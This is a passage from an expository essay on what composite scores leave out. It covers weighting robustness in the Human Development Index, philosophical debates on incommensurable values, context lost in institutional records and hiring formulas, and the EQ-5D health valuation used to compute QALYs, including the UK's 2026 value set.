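where G is the lead under equal weights and L is the largest lead that any other weights could give to the lower-ranked country. If no weights could put that country ahead, r is 100 per cent. For Ireland and Canada, G is 0.006, L is 0.037 and r is about 14 per cent. That means someone could take 14 per cent of the total weight, equally from the three components, and hand it out again in any way without putting Canada ahead. If all of it went to health, the two countries would draw level. Health would then have a weight of about 43 per cent instead of 33, which is hardly an eccentric view of human development.

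Only four of the 45 pairs among the top ten countries were fully robust, meaning that no weights could reverse their order, and only 20 had an r of at least 25 per cent. Across all 177 countries, however, 69.7 per cent of pairs were fully robust and about 92 per cent had an r of at least 25 per cent. Most of the ranking therefore didn't depend on the weights, but the order near the top often did.

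The index has used a geometric mean since 2010, and the same test can be run on the logarithms of its components. Comparisons over time look less secure. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) examined the improvements the index recorded for countries between 1980 and 2013, and found that more than two-thirds failed to hold under at least some of the alternative weights they considered. These tests vary only the weights, so they don't show how rescaling the components or choosing different ones would affect the results.

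### Whether one of two applicants must be better

Some philosophers doubt that there are always right weights for a firm to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example by Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. But they don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. In the encyclopedia's terms, this makes the two careers incommensurable.

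The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. For two options X and Y, and a slightly better version of X called X+, it runs as follows:

1. X is neither better nor worse than Y.
2. X+ is better than X.
3. X+ is not better than Y.
4. So X and Y are not equally good, because anything better than X would then be better than Y too.

Suppose a hiring panel thinks that neither A nor C is better, and then learns that A deserves 7 for teamwork instead of 6. A has improved, but the panel may still see no winner. The sum cannot represent that judgement, because A and C were tied at 18 and A now leads 19 to 18. No other scoring rule can represent it either, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* makes the same point about merely ordinal scores. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value,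 and choice* that giving each option a range of values instead of a single one doesn't help with the relation she has in mind.

Chang uses two examples to argue that a panel may be unable to pick the better applicant because neither is better, rather than because it can't tell which one is. In the first, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is unclear what fact about their own taste they could be missing. In the second, a philosophy department compares two candidates, Aye and Bea, by the talent they have shown in their writing. The committee studies the work in detail, takes opinions from around the world and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks this is positive evidence that neither is better, and that anyone who calls it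 ignorance must explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

Another version of the argument doesn't rely on a judgement about any particular pair. Chang starts with a career so well paid that it is better than some very different career, then cuts its salary a dollar at a time until it is worse. She assumes that a single dollar can't turn a better career into a worse one, so at some salary the career must be neither better nor worse. It can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

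Most people who accept the argument conclude that the options can't be compared, but Chang disagrees. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If such a small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and they aren't equally creative, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

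### Sen on leaving pairs unranked

Sen's case for incomplete rankings is more practical. People who can't agree on exact weights can often agree on a range, and Sen points out that more pairs can be ranked as the ranges narrow. If the panel agrees only that skill matters at least as much as reliability, then A ranks at least as high as B, but C could come first or last. If it agrees that skill should have a weight of at least 0.4 and reliability at most 0.3, the order is A, B, C, whatever the exact weights. Sen would leave any remaining pairs unranked and sees no great failure in doing so.

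Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. By dominance alone, A, B and C are maximal, D is not, and no applicant is optimal. The firm still has to hire someone, and it can reasonably hire A, B or C. Sen compares someone who refuses to choose until they have found the best option to Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better.

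Some gaps in a ranking, where two options are left unranked, are tentative and will close when more information arrives, such as an applicant's references. Others remain however carefully people reason, and Sen thinks that leaving the pair unranked can then be a reasoned conclusion. He denies that these gaps come from the lack of a common unit. A person who loves bananas and hates apples chooses between them easily, though no unit measures both.

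Not everyone accepts that a maximal option is good enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options. Parity would count, but if two applicants were truly incomparable, the firm could not justify choosing either.

### Broome's reply that the hard cases are vague

John Broome thinks cases like Raz's are only vague. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and bluish purple definitely isn't. For some colours in between there is no definite answer, because "redder" has no sharp boundary. We could make the word precise in several acceptable ways, and the answer would depend on which we chose. Broome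 holds that "better" is vague in the same way.

He used to base this view on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries but doesn't care how large they are beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which would make France definitely large rather than borderline.

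Broome now relies more on a puzzle about choices over time, based on Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain to stay, and the next day gives up staying for a more dangerous passage. If staying is definitely neither better nor worse than either passage, both choices were permissible, even though together they left him with the dangerous passage when he could have had the safe one. If "better" is vague, at least one of his choices was wrong on every precise meaning of the word, though there may be no fact about which. Broome thinks this is the right verdict.

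In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang defends her earlier claim that hard choices differ from borderline cases. Simply deciding to call a man with thinning hair bald settles the question, but Chang thinks that if a panel simply decides to call A better than C, how they compare remains open.

The applicant example gives Broome's view some support. Each acceptable set of weights can be treated as one precise meaning of "better applicant". With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A beats C. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, C wins, and still wins by 7.2 to 5.0 after A's teamwork improves to 7. Each set gives an ordinary ranking, but if both are acceptable, neither applicant is definitely better, even after the small improvement. So the small-improvement pattern doesn't by itself prove that there is a fourth relation. But vagueness doesn't justify publishing a single ranking, because a firm that announces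 that A beat C by 6.6 to 5.7 has picked one of several acceptable meanings and reported only that result.

### When one number is enough

Flattening does little harm when the dimensions move together. With two components and no ties, the share of pairs that dominance can rank is

(1 + τ) / 2

where τ, known as Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that both components put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If τ is 0.8, dominance ranks 90 per cent of pairs, and the weights can affect only the remaining 10 per cent. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, show that robust comparisons are linked to this kind of association, and examine how common such comparisons are in the Human Development Index and in indices of economic freedom and environmental performance. Strong association also makes some components redundant. Wang and colleagues expect that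 screening applicants on one attribute will cause fewer errors when the attributes are highly correlated.

Selection can weaken that association. Skill and reliability might be correlated among all applicants, but if the firm shortlists only people whose grades total exactly 18, then among those with the same teamwork grade, each extra point of skill comes with one point less of reliability. A milder form of this effect probably helps explain why so few comparisons among the top ten countries were robust. The weights therefore tend to matter most when a firm chooses between finalists.

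One number is also enough when the decision depends only on the combined value. A firm that pays a clerk for each file needs only the weekly total, not the count for each day. One way to check is to ask whether anyone would want to treat two profiles with the same score differently. A and C both total 18, but a manager might pair A with a careful colleague and give C extra training, and she needs the separate grades to decide that.

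## What is lost and gained when context is left out

Even the separate grades leave out most of what the interviewers learned. Suppose applicant A got a 3 for reliability after missing a lot of work last year. The interviewer also heard that A had been caring for a dying parent, but the form had no space for that. A manager at head office who sees only the grades can't tell why A got the 3.

### Why strangers need simpler information

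In *The Limits of Data*, an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nguyen (2024) argues that better data collection can't fully prevent this kind of loss. Nguyen, a philosophy professor, gives every student essay written comments and a letter grade. In the comments he can judge one essay by its originality and another, which explains Aristotle, by its rigour, and he can refer to things that came up in class. A law school's admissions office could do very little with thousands of such comments, but anyone can understand a B, and a computer can average it with grades from other teachers.

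Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, whose book *Trust in Numbers* examines why officials came to rely on quantification. Porter describes information as communication between people who don't know each other and so have no personal basis for a shared understanding. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Large institutions need information that many people can collect, that strangers can use and that someone can add up.
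2. Strangers don't share the background of the people who collected it.
3. So the information has to mean the same thing to people who lack that background.
4. The institution must therefore leave out whatever only insiders can interpret, or replace it with something simpler.

An institution has to leave out more context as its audience widens. One of Porter's examples is the "hide", an old measure of land equal to the amount needed to support an average family. To assess a hide, someone had to know how fertile the soil was, how many fish and deer there were, and what happened in a drought. Centralised bureaucracies preferred acres, which a stranger can measure, though they don't show how many people the land will feed. Similarly, according to the sociologist Jennifer Lena, the US Congress suspected favouritism in the National Endowment for the Arts and made it justify its grants by ticket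 sales, which are easy for anyone to understand but a poor measure of good art.

Institutions also prefer procedures that any trained employee can repeat with about the same result. The legal limit of 0.08 per cent blood alcohol, for example, gives up some validity to gain reliability. Drivers become impaired at different levels, so the limit misclassifies some of them, but two police officers with breathalysers will get similar readings.

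Porter's point about strangers is close to what the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) called commensuration, or turning different qualities into amounts of one common quantity. Some people object to this conversion itself, whatever the amounts. Espeland studied the Yavapai, a people in Arizona whose land a planned federal dam would have flooded. The Yavapai refused the government's money because they did not think of the land as having a price.

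Nguyen worries most about institutions that define success by such data. In a case he takes from Sina Fazelpour and David Danks, university administrators wanted an algorithm to predict "student success", and they used graduation and drop-out rates as the target variable. Nobody had a large dataset on which students became wiser or more curious. (Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people go on to adopt such a metric as their own goal.)

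This shows that there is a trade-off, but not how large it is in a given case. Nguyen accepts that specialists who share technical training, such as forensic doctors, can exchange richer data among themselves. Reich (2018), in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality*, finds the same trade-off in engineering, where a measure designed for a narrower context is more valid there but less useful elsewhere. Nguyen doesn't want institutions to give up data. He points out that personal accounts leave room for bias, and that trusting local experts leaves room for corruption.

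### Missing details and misread details

An institution can lose context because nobody recorded a detail, or because someone recorded it and a later reader misunderstood it. A gap in a CV can involve both problems. Suppose 100 applicants each have a one-year gap. Sixty of them were caring for a relative and would do the job as well as anyone. The other 40 had lost their jobs for poor work and would score 2.5 points lower on a perfect measure of performance. The average difference is

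(60 × 0 + 40 × 2.5) / 100 = 1 point.

If the firm takes one point off for an employment gap, the deduction will be correct on average for the 100 applicants with gaps but wrong for every one of them. The firm could fix this by recording the reason for each gap, if applicants were willing to give it.

A score is easy to misread without context, and recording more data may not fix the problem. A patient who rates his pain at 6 out of 10 may be recovering well if he said 9 yesterday, while the same rating from a patient who usually says 2 may be a warning. A nurse who knows both patients will respond to them differently, but a researcher who averages the scores treats them as the same. The hospital could also record yesterday's score, but someone would have to know in advance that it mattered, and two patients might still mean different things by a 6.

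### Labels that caseworkers would not write down

Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, found both problems in a Danish job centre, where the municipality hoped to use AI to predict long-term unemployment. They spent four weeks there, spread over seven months, and observed and interviewed seven caseworkers.

The caseworkers had to put people on cash benefits into one of two legal categories. Those in group 2.2 were supposed to be able to take a job within three months, and had to apply for at least two jobs a week or temporarily lose their benefits. Those in group 2.3 had problems besides unemployment. One man was in group 2.2 even though he hadn't worked for eight years, because his caseworker lacked the documents needed to move him to group 2.3.

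The caseworkers therefore added their own labels. They called a 2.2 "light" or "good" if the person really could work, and "heavy" if the person probably couldn't. The labels affected how caseworkers treated clients. One caseworker invited only "the best 2.3's" to a course on job skills. Another allowed a "heavy" client, who struggled even to get up in the morning, to make two applications in a fortnight instead of four.

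None of these labels went into the files. When developers tried to build a prediction model from the files, they found that the most common recorded reasons for leaving a group were "other" and "change to other match group".

The job centre's caseworkers could easily have typed the labels into clients' files, but they thought it would be wrong. Clients had a right to read their files and might be hurt to see themselves described as "heavy". Outsiders might misunderstand the word, since a client could be "heavy" because of illness, addiction or many years on benefits. The caseworkers also feared that a written label would stay with someone who had changed. One had taken over a client whom a colleague described as aggressive, and found that he wasn't aggressive at all.

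This was one office, and its staff knew that AI was coming and were sceptical of it, so caseworkers elsewhere may record more. Leaving labels out of the records also had a drawback for clients, which the staff seem not to have stressed. The unwritten labels included "the lazy" and "the psychopaths", and a client who can't see such a label can't dispute it, even if they lose a place on a course because of it.

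Context can also disappear before anyone has built the system. The Dutch public employment service, UWV, invited companies to bid for a program that would match jobseekers with vacancies using a standard list of skills. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines the tender documents. UWV covered privacy and security in detail in these documents, but set no minimum standard for the quality of the matches. It asked for a way for caseworkers to give feedback on results, but didn't make clear whether they could see why the program had suggested a job. It mentioned neither a complaints procedure for jobseekers nor discrimination law.

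UWV's own staff presumably knew that all of this mattered, but an outside supplier working from the documents could meet every requirement in them without providing any of it. De Troya and colleagues call this a misabstraction, a simplified description that leaves out something critical and causes trouble when people use the result in the real setting. Their analysis identifies risks rather than harms, because the program did not exist yet, and they acknowledge that UWV may already have had a complaints procedure.

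### People as cases and people with stories

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat argues that leaving out context also affects which injustices people notice. Algorithms and bureaucracies treat each person as a case, in effect a row in a spreadsheet with the same columns as everyone else's. In ordinary life, people more often understand each other through stories, in which events happen in order and people have reasons for what they do. A spreadsheet could show that a man is at an age when most people buy life insurance, while a story about him could include that he has just become a father and that a colleague has suddenly died.

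Kiviat connects this to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative justice, which concerns how an institution treats people relative to one another, and noncomparative justice, which concerns whether it gives each person what they are due, regardless of what others get. An auditor checking whether a bank treats men and women equally needs the same facts about thousands of customers. A teacher deciding whether a student deserves her A may need to know only about that student, including whether she stole the answer key. Kiviat claims that records make comparative questions easier to ask and noncomparative ones harder, though not impossible. A firm that takes one point off for every career gap treats all 100 applicants alike, but each of the 60 carers can still object that they did nothing to deserve the deduction.

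People have raised this sort of objection to car insurance pricing in the United States, where insurers use credit scores to help set prices. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines why policymakers resisted. According to a summary in The Society Pages, the policymakers sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* reports a national survey in which Americans thought some kinds of data much fairer to use than others, even after learning that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. The survey shows that accuracy alone doesn't satisfy people, though it can't settle what is fair.

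Listening to stories can make decision-makers more generous. In research by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon, described in a Jotwell review, landlords who considered applicants individually were more likely to forgive a criminal record than those who used screening algorithms. But a landlord may find a story more convincing when the applicant resembles him. Kiviat acknowledges that stories can bring back bias, and concludes that a full judgement of fairness needs both cases and stories.

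Comparisons may need context too, because someone has to decide which people are alike in the ways that matter. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that under structural injustice, algorithms alone don't have a nuanced enough model of which cases are relevantly similar.

### Simple formulas against experts

In many tests by psychologists, experts who know the whole story have usually predicted no better than formulas that use a few numbers, and often worse. Paul Meehl reached this conclusion in a 1954 book after comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. Even formulas with equal weights, which Robyn Dawes defended in a 1979 paper, often predict better than an expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later review by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially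 better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods were about equally accurate.

The main evidence on hiring is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013). It combines 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and experts both predicted the same outcome. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the outcome.

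| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula fits the people it was developed on better than it will fit new ones, and the strictest estimate allows for this. On that estimate, the formula loses its advantage for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, but experts don't do better than it on any outcome. The formula's correlation with job performance is 0.44, more than 50 per cent higher than the experts', but this accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation in performance, against 8 per cent for the experts.

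Before any correction, the formula had a higher correlation than the experts' judgments in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 graduate students, for whom faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. The formula predicted better than the experts in all eight samples where it gave every component equal weight. But the evidence is limited. Only two samples concern training, and some of the studies date from the 1940s and 1950s.

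### Why the experts do worse

Kuncel and colleagues think the main reason experts predict less well than formulas is that experts are inconsistent. An expert might give a lot of weight to past achievements for one applicant and very little for the next. These adjustments would improve predictions if they reflected real insight, but earlier research found that they add almost nothing. When researchers worked out the average weights an expert uses and applied them to everyone, the resulting formula predicted better than the expert.

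If an expert has no insight beyond how they weight the information, their correlation with the outcome is

r = R × G × S

where R is the correlation that the best weighted formula achieves, G is how closely the expert's usual weighting agrees with that formula, and S is how consistently the expert applies it. Suppose R is 0.44, and G and S are both 0.8. The expert then gets 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28, which happens to match the average for job performance. Applying the expert's own weights consistently would raise this to 0.35. The values of G and S are invented, but they show that two moderate faults are enough to explain a large gap.

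Dawes's result about equal weights is consistent with the earlier examples, where changing the weights changed which applicant won, because weights can matter among the finalists while barely affecting the ranking of all applicants. Suppose a firm has two test scores on the same scale, with a correlation of 0.5. A total that counts the first test double has a correlation of 0.98 with a total that counts them equally, so the two totals rank applicants in nearly the same order and predict about equally well. Giving a helpful quality a negative weight would do much more damage. If the equal-weight total subtracted the second score instead of adding it, its correlation with the double-weighted total would fall to 0.19.

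Experts sometimes know something decisive that the formula can't take into account. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula in that case, but experts tend to find too many exceptions, and most of them aren't as clear as a broken leg.

Experts are still needed. Kuncel and colleagues think people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. An interviewer who hears why A missed work can take that into account when grading A's reliability, and the firm can then combine the grades by a fixed rule. Some of the context still affects the score, though nobody at head office can see it there.

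### Consistency, accountability and prejudice

A fixed rule has advantages apart from accuracy. It gives identical applications the same score, no matter who handles them or how tired that person is. The firm can also publish the rule, so that applicants can check the arithmetic and dispute the weights. Nguyen himself calls the demand for public data a powerful tool against bias and corruption. But numbers can help officials avoid responsibility, and Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The rule makes a firm more accountable only if someone has to defend the choice of qualities and weights.

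Standard records also help people discover prejudice. Researchers can show that courts give Black men longer sentences than others for the same crimes, but only because the courts record race, offence and sentence in the same way for everyone. Nobody could run a similar check on the Danish caseworkers' labels. A fixed rule also prevents an interviewer from excusing a gap for applicants he likes while penalising others for it.

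But it can't remove prejudice already in the data, as the example of ranking people by past salary showed. A good result on a statistical test of fairness also doesn't guarantee that people are better off. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to be only vaguely related to what happens to people in the real world.

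### Whether the recorded outcome was the right one

Kuncel and colleagues combined studies that judged experts and formulas by recorded outcomes, such as supervisors' ratings, promotions and grades, all of which are proxies. Suppose supervisors give high ratings to people who speak up in meetings and overlook those who quietly correct other people's mistakes. A formula that predicts the ratings well would then favour the talkers, and an expert who chose the quiet workers would seem to have poor judgement.

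A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a prediction has a correlation of a with the ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of b with real performance, then the correlation between the prediction and real performance can lie anywhere from

ab − √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²) to ab + √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²).

Suppose the ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with real performance. The formula's correlation with the ratings is 0.44, so its correlation with real performance could be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.98. The experts' correlation with the ratings is 0.28, so their correlation with real performance could be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.94. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the correlations with the ratings don't prove whether the formula or the experts are better at predicting real performance.

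These results still favour the formula to some extent. If the ratings are the only link between the predictions and real performance, the formula's correlation with real performance is 0.26 and the experts' is 0.17. To prefer the experts, one would have to believe that they notice something valuable that the ratings miss, consistently enough to make up the difference. That is possible, but critics of formulas have mostly shown that recorded outcomes are incomplete, which is not evidence that experts predict the missing part any better. Inconsistent judgement would probably make the experts' predictions of that part less accurate too.

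Accuracy would not fully answer Kiviat's objection, since an applicant with a good reason for a gap may deserve a chance to explain it even if the explanation doesn't improve the firm's predictions. But a firm could test the claim about accuracy by asking colleagues to describe in detail the work of a few dozen people it had hired, including the help they gave others, and comparing those descriptions with what the formula and the interviewers had each predicted.

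## One number for health: the EQ-5D questionnaire and the quality-adjusted life year

Health economists interview members of the public to set the weights in their health scores, whereas employers who score job applicants usually choose the weights without asking anyone. Some health services use these health scores when deciding which medicines to buy. Many of the scores are based on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that first appeared in 1990. The EuroQol Group, a research foundation, develops and licenses it.

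The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For each, patients choose one of five levels, from no problems (1) to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity (5). The answers form a five-digit profile. For example, 21143 means slight problems with walking, severe pain and moderate anxiety or depression. There are 3,125 (5⁵) possible profiles, which economists call health states. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels and so 243 states.

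The EQ-5D's five questions don't cover every aspect of health. None is about hearing, so someone who went deaf could still have the profile for full health, 11111, unless the deafness affected their mood or usual activities. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on what to fund, prefers the EQ-5D for adults. But NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), a review of the case for changing its methods, confirms that its committees can accept other measures when there is evidence that the EQ-5D doesn't suit a condition.

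Economists turn a profile into one number using a table called a value set. Full health has a value of 1 and a state equivalent to death has a value of 0, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) by ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. States that people consider worse than death have negative values.

### Trading years of life for health

The values come from a method called time trade-off, which asks people how many years of life they would give up to avoid poor health. An interviewer describes a health state and asks the participant to imagine living in it for 10 years and then dying. The alternative is a shorter life of x years in full health. The interviewer changes x until the participant finds the two lives equally good. If a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in the state counts as v, then

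10v = x, so v = x / 10.

Someone who would accept 7 healthy years in place of the 10 gives the state a value of 0.7.

This doesn't work for people who would rather die at once than spend 10 years in the state, because x can't go below zero. For them, the interviewer adds 10 healthy years before the 10 years in the state, and compares that 20-year life with x years in full health:

10 + 10v = x, so v = (x − 10) / 10.

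A participant who would take 6 healthy years over the 20-year life gives the state a value of −0.4. One who would give up all the healthy years gives it −1, the lowest value possible in the interview.

Both formulas assume that every year counts equally, so someone who would give up 3 years out of 10 would also give up 6 out of 20. Their results reflect people's attitudes to time as well as to health. A participant who cares little about what happens nine years from now will readily give up the last years, which makes the health state look worse than they think it is.

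Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used this method with 1,200 adults representative of the UK population in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Nearly 92 per cent took part by video call. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports that the interviews took place in 2023 and that each participant valued 10 states. Participants could mark answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those answers.

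### From 102 states to 3,125

The interviews covered only 102 states, with an average of about 118 answers for each, so the values of the other 3,000 or so had to come from a statistical model. The result, as ISPOR describes it, is a set of deductions, one for each level below full health on each dimension, which makes 20 numbers to estimate. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that estimating them takes about 1,000 people, because each person provides so little information.

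Rowen and colleagues chose a random effects Tobit model. The random effects account for the fact that one person's answers tend to resemble each other, for example because that person would give up hardly any time for anything. The Tobit part accounts for the fact that an answer of −1 may stand for a lower value that the interview couldn't record. ISPOR acknowledges that the model can't account for every feature of the data at once.

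The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the older three-level value set, which Paul Dolan published in 1997 using interviews from 1993. To value a state, economists start from 1 and subtract these amounts:

| Dimension | Level 2 (some problems) | Level 3 (extreme problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
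| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

They also subtract 0.081 if there is any problem at all, and a further 0.269 if any dimension is at level 3.

Suppose Ruth has some problems with walking, washing and her usual activities, and moderate pain, but is not anxious or depressed. Her profile is 22221. Tom has no physical problems but is extremely anxious or depressed, so his profile is 11113. Their values are

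Ruth: 1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.104 − 0.036 − 0.123 = 0.587
Tom: 1 − 0.081 − 0.236 − 0.269 = 0.414.

Neither profile dominates the other, so the ranking depends on the deductions, which place Ruth higher. Without the 0.269 deduction, Tom's value would be 0.683 and he would rank above her.

Very different profiles can also have almost the same value. A patient whose only difficulty is some problems with walking (21111) has a value of 0.850, while one whose only difficulty is moderate anxiety or depression (11112) has a value of 0.848. Someone who saw only the values couldn't tell which patient needed a physiotherapist and which needed a psychologist.

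The 0.269 applies only once, however many dimensions are at level 3. Going from moderate to extreme anxiety or depression therefore lowers the score by 0.434 for someone with no other problems, but by only 0.165 for someone already in extreme pain. Otherwise, any given further problem lowers the score by the same amount whatever else is wrong. The value set can't represent someone like the woman in the earlier example, whose choice between pain and a wheelchair depended on her mood.

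### Multiplying values by years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health or its equivalent. To work out someone's QALYs, economists multiply the value of each state by the time spent in it and add up the results:

QALYs = v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + v₃t₃ + …

Ten years in Ruth's current state equal 5.87 QALYs. If a treatment removed all her problems except the moderate pain, her profile would be 11121 and its value 0.796. Over 10 years she would gain 10 × (0.796 − 0.587) = 2.09 QALYs, before the discount that economists usually apply to future years. If the treatment cost £50,000 more than her current care, the extra cost would be about £24,000 per QALY gained, which economists call the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio.

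In April 2026, the government raised NICE's threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. At £24,000, Ruth's treatment would probably count as good value.

Calculating quality-adjusted life years involves adding gains in quality of life to gains in length of life. The values given to health states must therefore rank the states correctly, equal differences in value must represent equal differences in quality, and zero must correspond to death.

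### How many comparisons the weights decide

Dominance can rank some pairs of states without any values at all. On one dimension, there are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to assign levels to two states, and the first state is at least as good in 15 of them. Across all five dimensions, the first state is therefore at least as good throughout in

15 × 15 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 759,375 cases.

The five-level EQ-5D describes 3,125 health states, which form 3,125 × 3,124 / 2 = 4,881,250 pairs of different states. In 756,250 of these pairs, or about 15 per cent, one state dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The ranking of the other 4,125,000 pairs depends on the value set. The older three-level questionnaire has more ties because it has fewer levels, and dominance ranks about 26 per cent of its pairs.

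These percentages count every pair equally, but real comparisons are often easier. A successful painkiller might reduce a patient's pain and change nothing else, in which case dominance is enough to establish that the patient is better off. But it doesn't establish how much better off, which NICE needs to know to judge a price. The weights therefore affect nearly every decision that uses QALYs, including those where nobody doubts that the treatment works.

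### What happened when Britain changed its weights

NICE had good reason to want a new value set. It had rejected a five-level set for England, published in 2018, after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. Analysts with answers to the five-level questionnaire therefore had to predict what the same patients would have answered on the three-level one, and then use values from the 1993 interviews.

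This workaround, known as mapping, could raise a patient's score when their health got worse. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, by Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, compared values for all 3,125 health states. The average was 0.322 with the new value set, 0.242 with the mapping that NICE recommended and 0.184 with an older conversion. The paper also examined all 12,500 cases in which a state gets worse by one level on one dimension and the others stay the same. The value rose in 1,425 of these cases (11.4 per cent) under NICE's mapping and in none under the new value set.

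NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) had already tested the effect of the change in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*. They took the economic models behind 39 past NICE decisions and converted the old values to new ones, leaving everything else unchanged, including the costs.

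| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other treatments that extend life | 11 | Rose in 7, fell in 4 | Fell in 7, rose in 4 |
| Other treatments that don't extend life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

The QALY gain rose for every cancer drug and fell for every treatment in the last row, including those for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis.

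The new set gives most states higher values and narrows the gaps between them, which explains the pattern. In an invented example, the severe form of a disease has a value of 0.50 under the old set and 0.65 under the new one, and the mild form goes from 0.80 to 0.85. A drug that gives someone with the severe form two more years of life gains 2 × 0.50 = 1.0 QALY under the old set and 1.3 under the new one. A drug that turns the severe form into the mild form for 10 years gains 10 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 3.0 QALYs under the old set but only 2.0 under the new one.

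If a treatment's price stays the same while its QALY gain shrinks, its cost per QALY rises by a larger percentage than the gain falls, because the gain is the denominator. When the gain falls by 37.5 per cent, for example, the cost per QALY becomes 1 / 0.625 = 1.6 times as high. With the average rise of 61.4 per cent, a treatment that used to cost £22,000 per QALY would cost about £35,500, moving it from below NICE's threshold range to just above it.

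The average comes from only 11 decisions, and NICE warns against applying it to all treatments that improve quality of life. Most of the treatments in those decisions had very small QALY gains, so even a small price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY. Based on confidential price data, NICE expects that patients will not lose much access. But the ABPI tested 71 appraisals and, according to Lamb, found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The ABPI has a financial interest because its members sell those medicines, but outsiders can't check NICE's price data.

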